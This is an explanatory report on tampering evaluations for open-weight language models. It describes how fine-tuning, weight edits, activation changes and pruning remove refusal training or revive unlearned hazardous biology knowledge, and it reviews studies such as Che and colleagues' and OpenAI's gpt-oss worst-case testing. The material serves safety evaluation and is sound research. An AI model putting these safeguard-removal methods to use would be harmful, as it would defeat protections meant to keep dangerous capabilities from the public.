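# Model tampering evaluations for open-weight AI: the lack of common standards and the burden on deployers

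## Open-weight models, their safeguards and how modification removes them

A model tampering evaluation is a safety test in which the evaluator trains an AI model further, or alters its inner workings in some other way, and then measures what the changed model will do and can do. Such tests matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the product of an international scientific exchange, lists testing for worst-case misuse before release, including deliberate retraining for harm, among its priorities for these models. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (*TamperBench*, 2026) built a shared toolkit for tampering evaluations because they found no standard approach, and existing studies differed in their attacks, their measures and their assumptions about the attacker.

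### Weights and release

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and some code for running them. During training, the developer feeds the model a huge quantity of text and gradually adjusts the weights until the output is good. The trained model's abilities and its tendency to refuse certain requests depend on these weights, so anyone with a copy of them has the model.

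The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes developers' release options as a scale from fully closed to fully open. At the closed end, outsiders have no access to the model, or can use it only through an app or by sending requests from their own software to the developer's servers. Some developers also let customers train a closed model further on those servers. A release is open-weight if the public can download the weights, as with Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. At the fully open end, the developer also publishes the training data and code, with no restrictions on use. Most developers of downloadable models keep their data and training code private, and some attach licence conditions, though people often call all these models "open source". The difference matters little for tampering, because the weights are enough to run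 and change the model.

Open weights let researchers study large models they could never afford to train, small firms adapt a model to a neglected language or a specialist task, and hospitals run one without sending patient data to anyone. But the developer gives up control of the model on the day of release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published that August. When the paper was written, people were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month from a single website.

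A developer cannot fully recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Removing the file from a website stops many casual users, and according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* this can still slow the model's spread, but anyone who saved a copy can keep using and sharing it. Monitoring is also difficult. Requests to a closed model go through the developer's servers, where staff can look for abuse and suspend accounts, whereas a downloaded model runs on the user's machine and need not send data to anyone. The developer can publish a corrected version, but the old one still works. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a fix helps only where people further down the chain adopt it. Some users will therefore keep using a model with flaws discovered after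 release, which is why so much of the argument about tampering tests concerns what happens before release.

Many open-weight models are not dangerous, because they are too weak to add much to what a person can already do with a search engine. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns against judging all open-weight models together, since even the ten most downloaded differ widely in capability and risk. The worry is about the strongest models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks.

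### Filters, refusal and missing knowledge

A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from helping people cause harm. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards by how much control the developer must keep over the environment where the model runs. Rules about who may use the model need the most control, and they lapse once the weights are public. An open-weight model can still come with an external filter, training to refuse harmful requests, or a gap in its knowledge.

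An external filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks a request before it reaches the main model or an answer before it reaches the user. Developers of closed models rely heavily on filters. In an open release, the filter is a separate file in the download, so a user can leave it out without tampering with the model. The UK AI Security Institute still considers filters worth publishing because they guard against accidents and unsophisticated misuse and give other developers something to build into products. But filters cannot count for much in an estimate of what a determined person could do with the weights.

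Trained refusal is part of the model itself. After the main training, the developer trains the model on examples of requests and preferred answers so that it declines the dangerous ones. Users cannot leave this safeguard out, but they can often get round it with a cleverly worded request. Such prompt-based attacks use only the model's input and work on both closed and open models. Someone who has the weights can also remove the refusal permanently, because refusal training mostly changes how the model responds to a request and leaves the underlying ability in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier paper by Jain and colleagues that describes fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over abilities that survive beneath it and that a little more training can revive.

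A model that lacks dangerous knowledge does not need to refuse requests for it. Developers try to produce such models either by filtering hazardous documents out of the data before training or by unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge from a finished model. Models made either way may score close to guessing on an ordinary quiz, but modifying them reveals a difference between the two methods.

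Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to a version of Llama 3 and tested it on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The original model answered 70% correctly. After the unlearning method they rated best, it answered 26% correctly, about what guessing among four options would give. The most effective prompt-based attack raised the score only to 28%, so an evaluator who tested only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The most effective modification raised it to 66%, which showed that unlearning had hidden most of the knowledge and removed little of it. With another of the eight methods, modification raised the score only to 36%, but the unlearned model struggled to write fluent text.

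Filtering a model's training data leaves less harmful knowledge for later retraining to revive. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in O'Brien and colleagues' research, reports that filtering can be more than ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added after training. However, Casper and colleagues find it promising for whole fields of science but much less so for simple tendencies such as toxicity or refusal, and they mention one failed attempt, on gpt-oss. A model trained on filtered data can also still answer from a textbook or paper that the user supplies with the question.

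### How people modify a model

Che and colleagues use "tampering" for any attack that changes a model's weights or internal activations rather than its input. The term also covers changes that weaken the safeguards but aren't meant as attacks.

Fine-tuning, the best-studied class of modification, continues training a finished model on a small, chosen set of examples. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights and, for the largest models, takes a lot of hardware. Low-cost fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers used alongside them, so far more people can do it.

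People can also edit weights directly, without further training, and this has become common. In May 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models that had their refusals removed by one kind of direct edit, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). This count of published files does not show how many people use the models or for what.

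Activations are the intermediate values a model computes while turning a request into an answer. A person who runs the model on their own machine can change the answer by altering these values, without modifying the stored weights.

Pruning, quantisation and merging are routine engineering techniques. Pruning deletes weights that contribute little, and quantisation stores each weight with less numerical precision, both to make the model smaller and faster. Merging combines the weights of two or more models to try to combine their strengths. Most people who use these techniques are not thinking about safeguards, yet Casper and colleagues cite research in which each technique impaired a model's safety. Tests of tamper resistance have concentrated on fine-tuning, so there is less evidence about other modifications.

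Hossain and colleagues separate malicious from accidental tampering by intent. A malicious user wants a model without restrictions and will use any method that works. Accidental tampering happens when a developer adapts the model for a legitimate purpose and weakens its safeguards as a side effect, which can happen even when every training example is harmless. Evaluators therefore have to search for the strongest attack when they test for malicious tampering, but should imitate what ordinary developers do when they test for accidental tampering. Dombrowski and colleagues observe that accidental tampering can also help malicious users, because a well-meaning developer may publish the weakened model or offer it as an online service, which they can then use without modifying anything.

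Casper and colleagues write that people can undo the safeguards of any model with enough further training on enough data. Tamper resistance is therefore a matter of degree, measured by how much modification a safeguard withstands before it fails. A claim of resistance means little unless it includes the attack budget, which is the training steps, examples, computing time or money that the attacker could use in the test.

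### The steps of a tampering evaluation

Stripped of detail, the procedure is short.

1. Measure the original model: how far it complies with harmful requests, and how well it does on tests of general ability.
2. Modify it by one method, within the attack budget.
3. Measure harmful compliance again, with the same requests and the same scoring.
4. Measure general ability again.
5. Go back to the original model and repeat with other methods, and with variations of each.
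6. Report the worst case.

Evaluators measure general ability again after a modification because a crude one can wreck the model. The model may stop refusing but give useless answers, and a test that counted only refusals would record this as a success for the attacker. Many evaluators therefore apply a utility constraint, which counts a modification only if the model keeps most of its general ability. Hossain and colleagues allowed a relative loss of at most 10% on a broad knowledge and reasoning test. They scored harmful compliance from 0 to 1, based on whether the answer complied and how specific and convincing it was. In all 21 models of their main experiment, at least one modification within that limit pushed the score above 0.74. Without the limit, some models scored even higher, but they had lost so much ability that the score no longer indicated a real danger.

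Evaluators report the result of the most successful attack they tried, because an attacker needs only one method that works. Someone with more skill or a larger budget may find a more effective one.

Compliance is also only half of the danger, since a model may answer willingly and get everything wrong. Dombrowski and colleagues combine the two halves into an estimate of what they call effective dangerous capabilities:

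effective dangerous capability = rate of compliance with harmful requests × accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge

The "safety gap" is the amount by which this product rises when the safeguards are removed. For example, a hypothetical model that answers 80% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 5% of harmful requests scores 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. If a modification raises compliance to 95% without changing knowledge, the score becomes 0.76 and the gap is 0.72. Dombrowski and colleagues accept that the measure is rough. They used multiple-choice questions in place of realistic tasks because they knew of no set of realistic dangerous questions with expert answers and thought that publishing one could be a security risk. Guessing also raises the score, so a model with no relevant knowledge that complied every time would still score about 0.25 on questions with four options.

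Worst-case capability tests measure what a model can do without its safeguards, rather than how long the safeguards last. Evaluators remove the safeguards first and, in some tests, also train the model to improve its dangerous skills. Results from both kinds of test need a baseline before they can guide a decision about release. The usual baseline is what people can already do with existing models and tools, and the risk that a release adds to it is called marginal risk.

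### Who does what

The developer trains the original model and publishes its weights. Before release, it alone decides who may examine the weights, and only the developer can change the original training in response to a bad result.

An outside evaluator, which may be a government institute, a company or a university group, tests a model it did not make. Before release, it depends on the access the developer grants. Once the weights are public, it can download them like anyone else, but its findings can no longer stop the release.

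Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope store and distribute models. They can set terms of service and remove models that violate them, but they struggle to find violations among so many uploads.

A modifier changes a released model and may publish the result as a derivative model. Tse and colleagues stress that a professional team can strip the safeguards once, and ordinary users with far less skill can then download the stripped version. They also note that the original model's use restrictions do not reliably carry over to re-uploaded derivatives.

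A deployer uses a model in its own product or service. A bank that fine-tunes an open-weight model for its customer helpline is both modifier and deployer. A smaller firm may instead use a derivative that several parties, in more than one country, have already modified, with no record of what each one changed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is still unclear who should be held responsible when a modified model causes harm.

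## The case for testing how well safeguards survive modification

In most safety tests of language models, an evaluator types prompts, or runs a program that searches for effective ones, and records how often the model gives a harmful answer. In a talk to other safety researchers, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) argued that prompt-based tests are not enough for any model, open or closed, and that resistance to tampering should be one of the main goals of research on safeguards.

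Casper gave two reasons for testing whether safeguards survive fine-tuning. The best current models lose their safeguards after very little fine-tuning. And when a model has a harmful ability, even one hidden behind a secret trigger, fine-tuning has so far brought it out at least as well as any other method. If so, a model that withstands fine-tuning will probably withstand most other attempts to bring out harmful behavior. Casper would use this resistance in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. For a closed model, he thinks resistance to a small amount of fine-tuning could be the basis of the whole case. For an open-weight model, he claims only that it might show the release is probably no worse than the alternatives people already have.

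### What a prompt test can establish

An evaluator who fails to get a harmful answer has learned only that the prompts they tried did not work. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) illustrates this with an imaginary cooking assistant that is asked how to get chips out of a deep fryer and a cake out of the oven. Asked plainly, the assistant recommends a utensil for the chips and gloves for the cake, so its risk score is 0. When the evaluator mentions that the kitchen has no utensils, the assistant suggests using fingers for the chips, and the score rises to 0.5. When the evaluator adds that there are no gloves either, both answers become dangerous and the score is 1. The assistant was the same in every test, and the early scores were low because the evaluator hadn't yet thought of the right prompt. Someone more determined could always do better, so any such score is a lower bound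 on how harmful the model's behaviour can be, and the worst case may be much worse.

Testing more prompts raises the bound, but nobody can test them all. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, different prompts of just 20 tokens. Che and colleagues note that the number of possible prompts for modern models far exceeds the number of particles in the known universe.

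Evaluators have missed much of what models can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a security benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. When other researchers gave the model better supporting tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that no evaluation can establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have found everything it can do.

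That conclusion applies to tampering tests too. If one attempt at fine-tuning fails to revive dangerous knowledge, a better one might succeed. Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluators can only fine-tune for skills they have examples of, so they cannot test for forms of attack that no human has yet thought of. Advocates of tampering tests therefore claim only that modification gets closer to the worst case than prompting does, and with less work. In the experiments of Che and colleagues, the two most effective prompt searches ran the model thousands of times to find their wording, while fine-tuning took a few dozen runs at most.

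Testing a modified model can also exaggerate the danger. Gal warns evaluators against developing an attack on the same questions they use for scoring. A model fine-tuned on those questions could memorise the answers, and its high score would then be weak evidence of danger.

Evaluators have a more direct reason to go beyond prompts when they test open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can modify them. In an early version of their paper, Che and colleagues said that prompt tests cannot evaluate realistic risks from open-weight models. In the published version, they say that such tests "cannot fully evaluate" those risks. This is more accurate, because many people download a model and never modify it, and a prompt test is a reasonable guide to what they could get from it.

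Casper and colleagues worry that, without common tampering tests, developers have an incentive to pass evaluations with superficial safeguards. Gal compares AI testing with the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, when American regulators found that the company's cars detected laboratory tests and cut their emissions during them. On the road, the same cars emitted nitrogen oxides at 40 times the permitted level. An AI developer can end up with a similar gap between test results and behaviour in use without cheating. Refusal training is an easy way to do well on prompt tests, and a developer judged only by those tests has little reason to build safeguards that are harder to remove.

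### Testing beyond the expected load

Che and colleagues borrow the engineering principle of testing safety-critical systems under stresses at least as extreme as those they will face in use. Engineers design buildings to carry several times their intended load, a multiple called the safety factor. *Generalizing the safety factor approach* (Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson, 2006) traces the use of safety factors in engineering design and toxicology.

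The principle suits AI partly because so little is known about future attacks. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, points out that designers use safety strategies against hazards whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate, as well as to reduce risks they can estimate. A prompt attack that no one has invented yet is a hazard of the first kind, but a developer can still leave a margin for it.

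However, Hansson's *Safety Factors* describes a balance between the danger of too little reserve capacity and the cost of unused reserve capacity. With language models, the drawback of a larger margin is often lost ability, as it was for the one unlearned model that largely withstood tampering.

The comparison with buildings works better for closed models than for open ones. If outsiders can only send prompts to a model, fine-tuning it in a test exceeds the expected load. Barnett and Thiergart regard access to fine-tuning as one of the few advantages an evaluator can have over an attacker, but note that it lasts only while the weights are secure. Once the weights are public, attackers are on "essentially the same footing" as evaluators. Fine-tuning is therefore the expected load for an open-weight model, and an evaluator who wants a safety margin has to use a larger attack budget, or more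 skill, than the likely attackers have.

### Eight ways to unlearn biology

The main evidence for this view comes from an experiment in which Che and colleagues used eight methods to make the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 unlearn hazardous biology. They trained one copy with each method and saved it at eight points during training, which gave them 64 models. They added a 65th that the inventors of one of the methods had released. To check whether their findings about unlearning also held for refusal, they used nine existing variants of the same Llama model. Eight of these, including Meta's own, were trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ninth was trained to comply with every request.

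They attacked each model in eleven ways. Five attacks used prompts. Three of these searched automatically for effective text, one had another AI model repeatedly revise the wording, and one used a prompt written by a person. The other six attacks tampered with the model itself. Two altered its activations, one pruned its weights, and three used fine-tuning, which was either full fine-tuning, fine-tuning that uses less compute, or harmless fine-tuning of the kind an ordinary developer might do. Each attack had to work for any question, so that a higher score would indicate recovered knowledge rather than a trick that forced one particular answer.

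To compare the unlearning methods, the researchers needed a measure that took account of damage to the rest of the model, since a model that has forgotten everything has also forgotten the dangerous parts. They defined an unlearning score:

unlearning score = (fall in hazardous-knowledge accuracy − fall in general ability) ÷ (original hazardous-knowledge accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

General ability is measured as a weighted average of three tests. Two are broad multiple-choice exams that count for 1/4 each. The third counts for 1/2, requires longer written answers, and is the only one that measures fluency. The original model scores 0 by definition. A model that does no better than chance on the hazardous questions, and has lost nothing else, scores 1.

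The highest score went to representation rerouting, a method that trains the model so that a forbidden topic sets off activations unrelated to the ones it set off before. The original Llama model scored 0.64 and 0.41 on the two exams and 0.78 on the written test, so its general ability was

0.64 × 1/4 + 0.41 × 1/4 + 0.78 × 1/2 ≈ 0.65

After rerouting, the three results were 0.61, 0.44 and 0.76, which average to about 0.64. The model had lost only 0.01 of its general ability. Its accuracy on hazardous biology, meanwhile, had fallen from 0.70 to 0.26, a drop of 0.44. Guessing gives 0.25, so the unlearning score was

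(0.44 − 0.01) ÷ (0.70 − 0.25) ≈ 0.96

This looks like almost perfect unlearning, but the same model reached an accuracy of 0.66 under the best tampering attack, compared with 0.28 under the best prompt attack. If we replace 0.26 with 0.66 in the formula and keep general ability unchanged, the unlearning score falls from 0.96 to about 0.07.

The same thing happened with most of the other methods. The table lists each method by Che and colleagues' short name and gives its best-scoring model's accuracy on hazardous biology.

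| Method | Unlearning score | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| ELM | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| RMU + LAT | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
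| GradDiff | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| TAR | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

The six methods with high scores kept the model usable. On those six, prompt attacks recovered 1 to 14 percentage points of accuracy and tampering recovered 31 to 47. The prompt results were also a poor guide to how the methods ranked against tampering. Representation rerouting did best of the six against prompts but second worst against tampering, while RMU ranked in the middle against prompts and did best against tampering. A developer who chose a method for an open-weight release based on prompt tests alone could easily have picked one of the weaker ones.

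Che and colleagues report that 16 steps of fine-tuning undid the best unlearning methods. A step is a single adjustment of the weights, and the original training of a large model takes a vast number of them. For six of the eight methods, one step raised accuracy by more than 25 points. One step is too little training to teach a model a field of biology, so the models must have kept the knowledge after unlearning.

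Some of the highest accuracies in the table may come from fine-tuning runs longer than 16 steps, since the paper's appendix also lists runs of 25 and 50 steps on the unlearned models. The one-step result does not depend on these longer runs. TAR, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, is a partial exception to the claim that every method failed, but its score on the written test had dropped from 0.78 to 0.12.

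Every model with refusal training also failed against at least one attack, and fine-tuning was among the most effective attacks.

The researchers also examined how much the eleven attacks differed as tests. They recorded how much each attack raised the accuracy of each of the 65 models, then applied principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding a few combined measures that account for most of the variation in the data. They weighted the models in proportion to their unlearning scores, so the badly damaged ones had little influence. Three combined measures accounted for 89% of the variation. If the attacks had all exploited unrelated weaknesses, three measures would have accounted for far less.

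Casper takes this as evidence that different attacks exploit similar mechanisms inside the model. That may be right, but overlap among the five prompt attacks explains part of the result. Their results had correlations between 0.78 and 0.97, so almost half of the columns in the grid nearly repeat one another. The corresponding figure for the refusal models was 96%, but a high figure is easy to get with only nine models. An evaluator with limited time should run a few attacks of different types and include fine-tuning, because the largest of the three measures mainly separated the two harmful kinds of fine-tuning from everything else.

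### Fine-tuning as a warning of future prompt attacks

So far the argument applies to models whose weights people can change. Che and colleagues also argue that tampering tests can show how a model will do against prompt attacks the evaluator has never seen, which would give developers of closed models a reason to run the tests too. To test this, they used their prompt attacks, which had played no part in the tampering, as stand-ins for future ones.

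The claim has two parts, and the evidence for them differs. The first is that models more vulnerable to tampering are also more vulnerable to prompt attacks. This held for the milder kinds of tampering. Across the 65 models, the success of activation changes, pruning and harmless fine-tuning correlated with the success of prompt attacks.

Fine-tuning also gives a conservative estimate, because it usually does at least as much damage as a prompt attack. On 64 of the 65 models, the more effective of the two harmful kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks. In a harder test, team members at the UK AI Security Institute used their own prompt attack, which the rest of the team could not access. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models, and the correlations with the milder forms of tampering were weaker than before.

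Among the nine off-the-shelf models, fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on all but one. The exception was the model trained to comply with everything, which had hardly any safeguards to remove. The researchers also tried Cascade, a private multi-turn attack by the company Haize Labs. Fine-tuning did not generally beat Cascade, so the bound did not generally hold against this stronger attack, though the two sets of results were correlated.

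Someone who has the weights can also use any prompt, so the best possible attack with access to the weights is at least as strong as the best possible attack without it. But a short fine-tuning run is not the best possible attack, and it is not guaranteed to outdo a clever prompt. "Conservative" therefore describes how the comparison came out on these models, not the kind of upper bound that Barnett and Thiergart say evaluations cannot provide.

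Evaluators usually have some results from prompt attacks already, so Che and colleagues also checked whether tampering tests add useful information. They tried to predict the success of the strongest prompt attack on each model from the results of four other attacks. The correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks, and rose modestly to 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks. Including tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions of prompt attacks' average success. The researchers suspect that the experiment understates the value of tampering tests, because their prompt attacks resemble one another more than a new kind of attack would resemble any of them. That is plausible, but a new kind of attack might also have less in common with tampering.

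All of this evidence comes from variants of one model with 8 billion parameters. Of the 65 models, 64 are snapshots from just eight methods, so the researchers decline to treat their correlations as formal statistical tests. In preliminary runs, Hossain and colleagues found two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, about as easy to tamper with as models of 8 billion. This gives some support for the view that fine-tuning also removes safeguards from larger models, but it has no bearing on whether fine-tuning can stand in for unseen prompts.

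The unlearning results also come from multiple-choice questions in one subject. A model can recognise the right answer among four and still be unable to guide anyone through a laboratory procedure. Che and colleagues compared their results with a separate biology evaluation from the UK AI Security Institute and found that most forms of tampering were only weakly informative about that evaluation's results. They conclude that tampering tests can help anticipate new attacks on the same task but are not necessarily informative about other tasks.

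Fine-tuning tests are still useful to developers of closed models. If a few steps of fine-tuning revive dangerous knowledge, the knowledge is in the model, and it would be unwise to assume that nobody will ever find a prompt that elicits it. If fine-tuning fails to revive it, the result is encouraging but less conclusive. For an open-weight model, the tests are useful even if they don't predict whether prompts will work, because attackers can fine-tune the model themselves.

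### What to learn from a test that every model fails

A developer might accept the whole argument and still see no point in running the test. The six unlearning methods that left the model usable all failed, as did every model with refusal training and all 21 models in Hossain and colleagues' main experiment. If the result is known in advance, the test cannot help anyone choose between two safeguards or decide whether to release a model.

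This is a good objection to a pass-fail test. Casper and colleagues say that developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". On that view, the useful result is how much effort an attacker needs, and there are signs that this differs between models. The UK AI Security Institute reports that filtering training data has an advantage over later defences. Hossain and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with its version from before final training. The strongest attack did almost equal damage to both, but the average attack did less to the finished model, so an attacker might have to search longer to find one that works.

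Even if a safeguard simply fails the test, the result can be useful to a developer who believed unlearning had removed the knowledge, because they would then have to judge the release as if the model still had it.

It is much less clear that the differences in effort are large enough to matter. Casper and colleagues point out that a model that resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning might still lose its safeguards to an attack that takes minutes and costs tens of dollars. They do not know whether the need to collect suitable training data would delay attackers further. Also, only one person has to make the effort, since everyone else can download the model with its safeguards removed.

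Resistance may be more useful against accidental tampering, where nobody is trying to defeat it. Hossain and colleagues found one defence that made almost no difference to malicious attacks but lowered the average harmfulness score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26.

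## The case for assuming safeguards are gone and measuring capability

One person can remove a model's safeguards and share the result with everyone else, so some developers and researchers see little point in measuring how long removal takes. They would instead assume the safeguards will be removed, measure what the unprotected model can do, and ask how much that adds to what people can already do. On this view, whether a model is safe to release depends on the dangerous knowledge it contains, however well or poorly it has been trained to refuse requests.

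The practical reason, given in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), is that a determined attacker could fine-tune the company's open-weight models to stop refusing or to become better at causing harm. The usual practice had been to report how often a new open-weight model refuses unsafe prompts, but that rate describes only the version the developer released.

### What a release adds

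In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue for judging a release by its marginal risk of deliberate misuse, compared with closed models and older technology such as web search. For example, much of the accurate information a language model might give about dangerous pathogens is also on the internet. They cite two studies from 2024 in which a language model did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. Both studies tested models far weaker than today's.

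Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. The analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, establishes how much of this harm already happens without open models, and describes how society defends against it. The analyst then gives evidence of what open models add to the risk, judges how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They claim that none of the six is enough on its own to show that open models increase the risk, but not that the studies were wrong.

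They also assessed two specific cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models, attackers already had such tools, and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models can be adapted to depict a particular person, many run on an ordinary laptop or phone, and there were already victims.

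Kapoor and colleagues do not think marginal risk alone can settle a release decision. Their framework cannot weigh the benefits of a release against its risks or cover risks nobody has thought of. They also expected their answers to change as models improved, which matters most for their conclusion about software flaws.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible before releasing it. Under its internal Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks severe risks in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat. The researchers concentrated on biology and cybersecurity,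 and left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was not close to High there and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist examples and a computing budget of millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's most effective training methods.

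OpenAI did two kinds of training. One removed the model's refusals, bringing the refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to zero without lowering scores on general ability. The other tried to increase dangerous skills. For biology, the model practised using a web browser and learned from specialist material. For cybersecurity, it practised on competition-style hacking puzzles. OpenAI did not release the modified models.

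The researchers then compared the modified gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so if the modified gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was presumably below High too. But OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so o3 was not its most worrying model.

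### The scores

The table gives the results of four biology tests as percentages, with the scores of human experts for comparison.

| Test | Task | Modified gpt-oss | o3 | Best other open model | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 75.7 | 76.9 | 74.6 | 80 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 | 54 |
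| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 | 36.4 |
| Long-form questions | Written answers about biological threats | 71.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 | about 20 |

On these figures, o3 outscored the modified gpt-oss on every test, though by about a point or less on two of them. The paper's chart shows o3 ahead on the tacit-knowledge test, but its text puts gpt-oss one point ahead. The model card lists o3 as the top scorer, which matches the chart. Either way, the two models are nearly tied on that test, and the evidence that gpt-oss is weaker than o3 comes mainly from the two tests of laboratory procedures.

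The long-form questions best show why OpenAI wanted to test a modified model. The released version scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the modified version scored 71.5, far above the expert baseline. An evaluator who tested only the released version would have missed this ability.

gpt-oss scored higher than the other open models on three tests, by 1.1, 4.4 and 7.3 points, and lower on the fourth. Wallace and colleagues call the lead on TroubleshootingBench statistically significant. The comparison favoured gpt-oss because they did not fine-tune the other models and ran them without a browser. With the same treatment, those models would probably have scored higher, narrowing the lead, so the comparison makes the release look riskier than it was.

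SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average the modified gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

The cybersecurity training achieved little. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the modified model scored 3 points below o3, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack unaided. The original gpt-oss had never refused a task in the cybersecurity tests, so removing its refusals could not help. Most of its failures came from weaknesses largely unrelated to hacking, such as misjudging time limits and abandoning promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts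 when searching public code in private, but doing so on a live system would risk discovery.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified gpt-oss had not reached High capability in either area. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the release might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models, without significantly advancing it. They also wrote that their findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

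### What the reviewers asked for

Before the release, OpenAI showed a draft of the study to SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to the model card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent.

METR (2025) made 17 of the 22 suggestions and published its own account, which OpenAI reviewed before publication under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI had asked only for suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. If a modified gpt-oss did well on ProtocolQA, that would cast doubt on the argument that it was safely below High.

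OpenAI then corrected faults in ProtocolQA that had inflated scores, and reran all the models. It gave gpt-oss extra training in spotting faulty procedures, so that a low score would be less likely to reflect a lack of practice. It also added TroubleshootingBench, whose questions come from 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that cannot be found online. Finally, it described the imagined attacker more precisely and separated wrong answers from refusals in its results.

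OpenAI declined to give the model several attempts at every test and keep the best one, because it expected little benefit. It also kept ProtocolQA among its criteria, although a reviewer wanted it removed because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly.

METR's one remaining serious concern was the lack of clear criteria for classing a model as High. When METR asked for them, OpenAI replied that the judgement is holistic. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see that the modified gpt-oss did no better than o3 on most tests, but not how far either model was from those thresholds.

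### A ceiling and a measure of effort

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) shows how easy it is to confuse the two kinds of test. It describes the gpt-oss study as an assessment of tamper resistance but then gives the tacit-knowledge scores, which estimate how capable the model becomes after a strong attacker has modified it. Those scores would be the same whether removing the refusals took ten minutes or ten weeks, and Wallace and colleagues do not report the smallest budget that would have been enough to remove them.

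In Dombrowski and colleagues' formula, assuming that the safeguards are gone sets compliance at 1 and leaves only accuracy on hazardous knowledge to measure. A resistance test measures how much work it takes to raise either compliance or accuracy.

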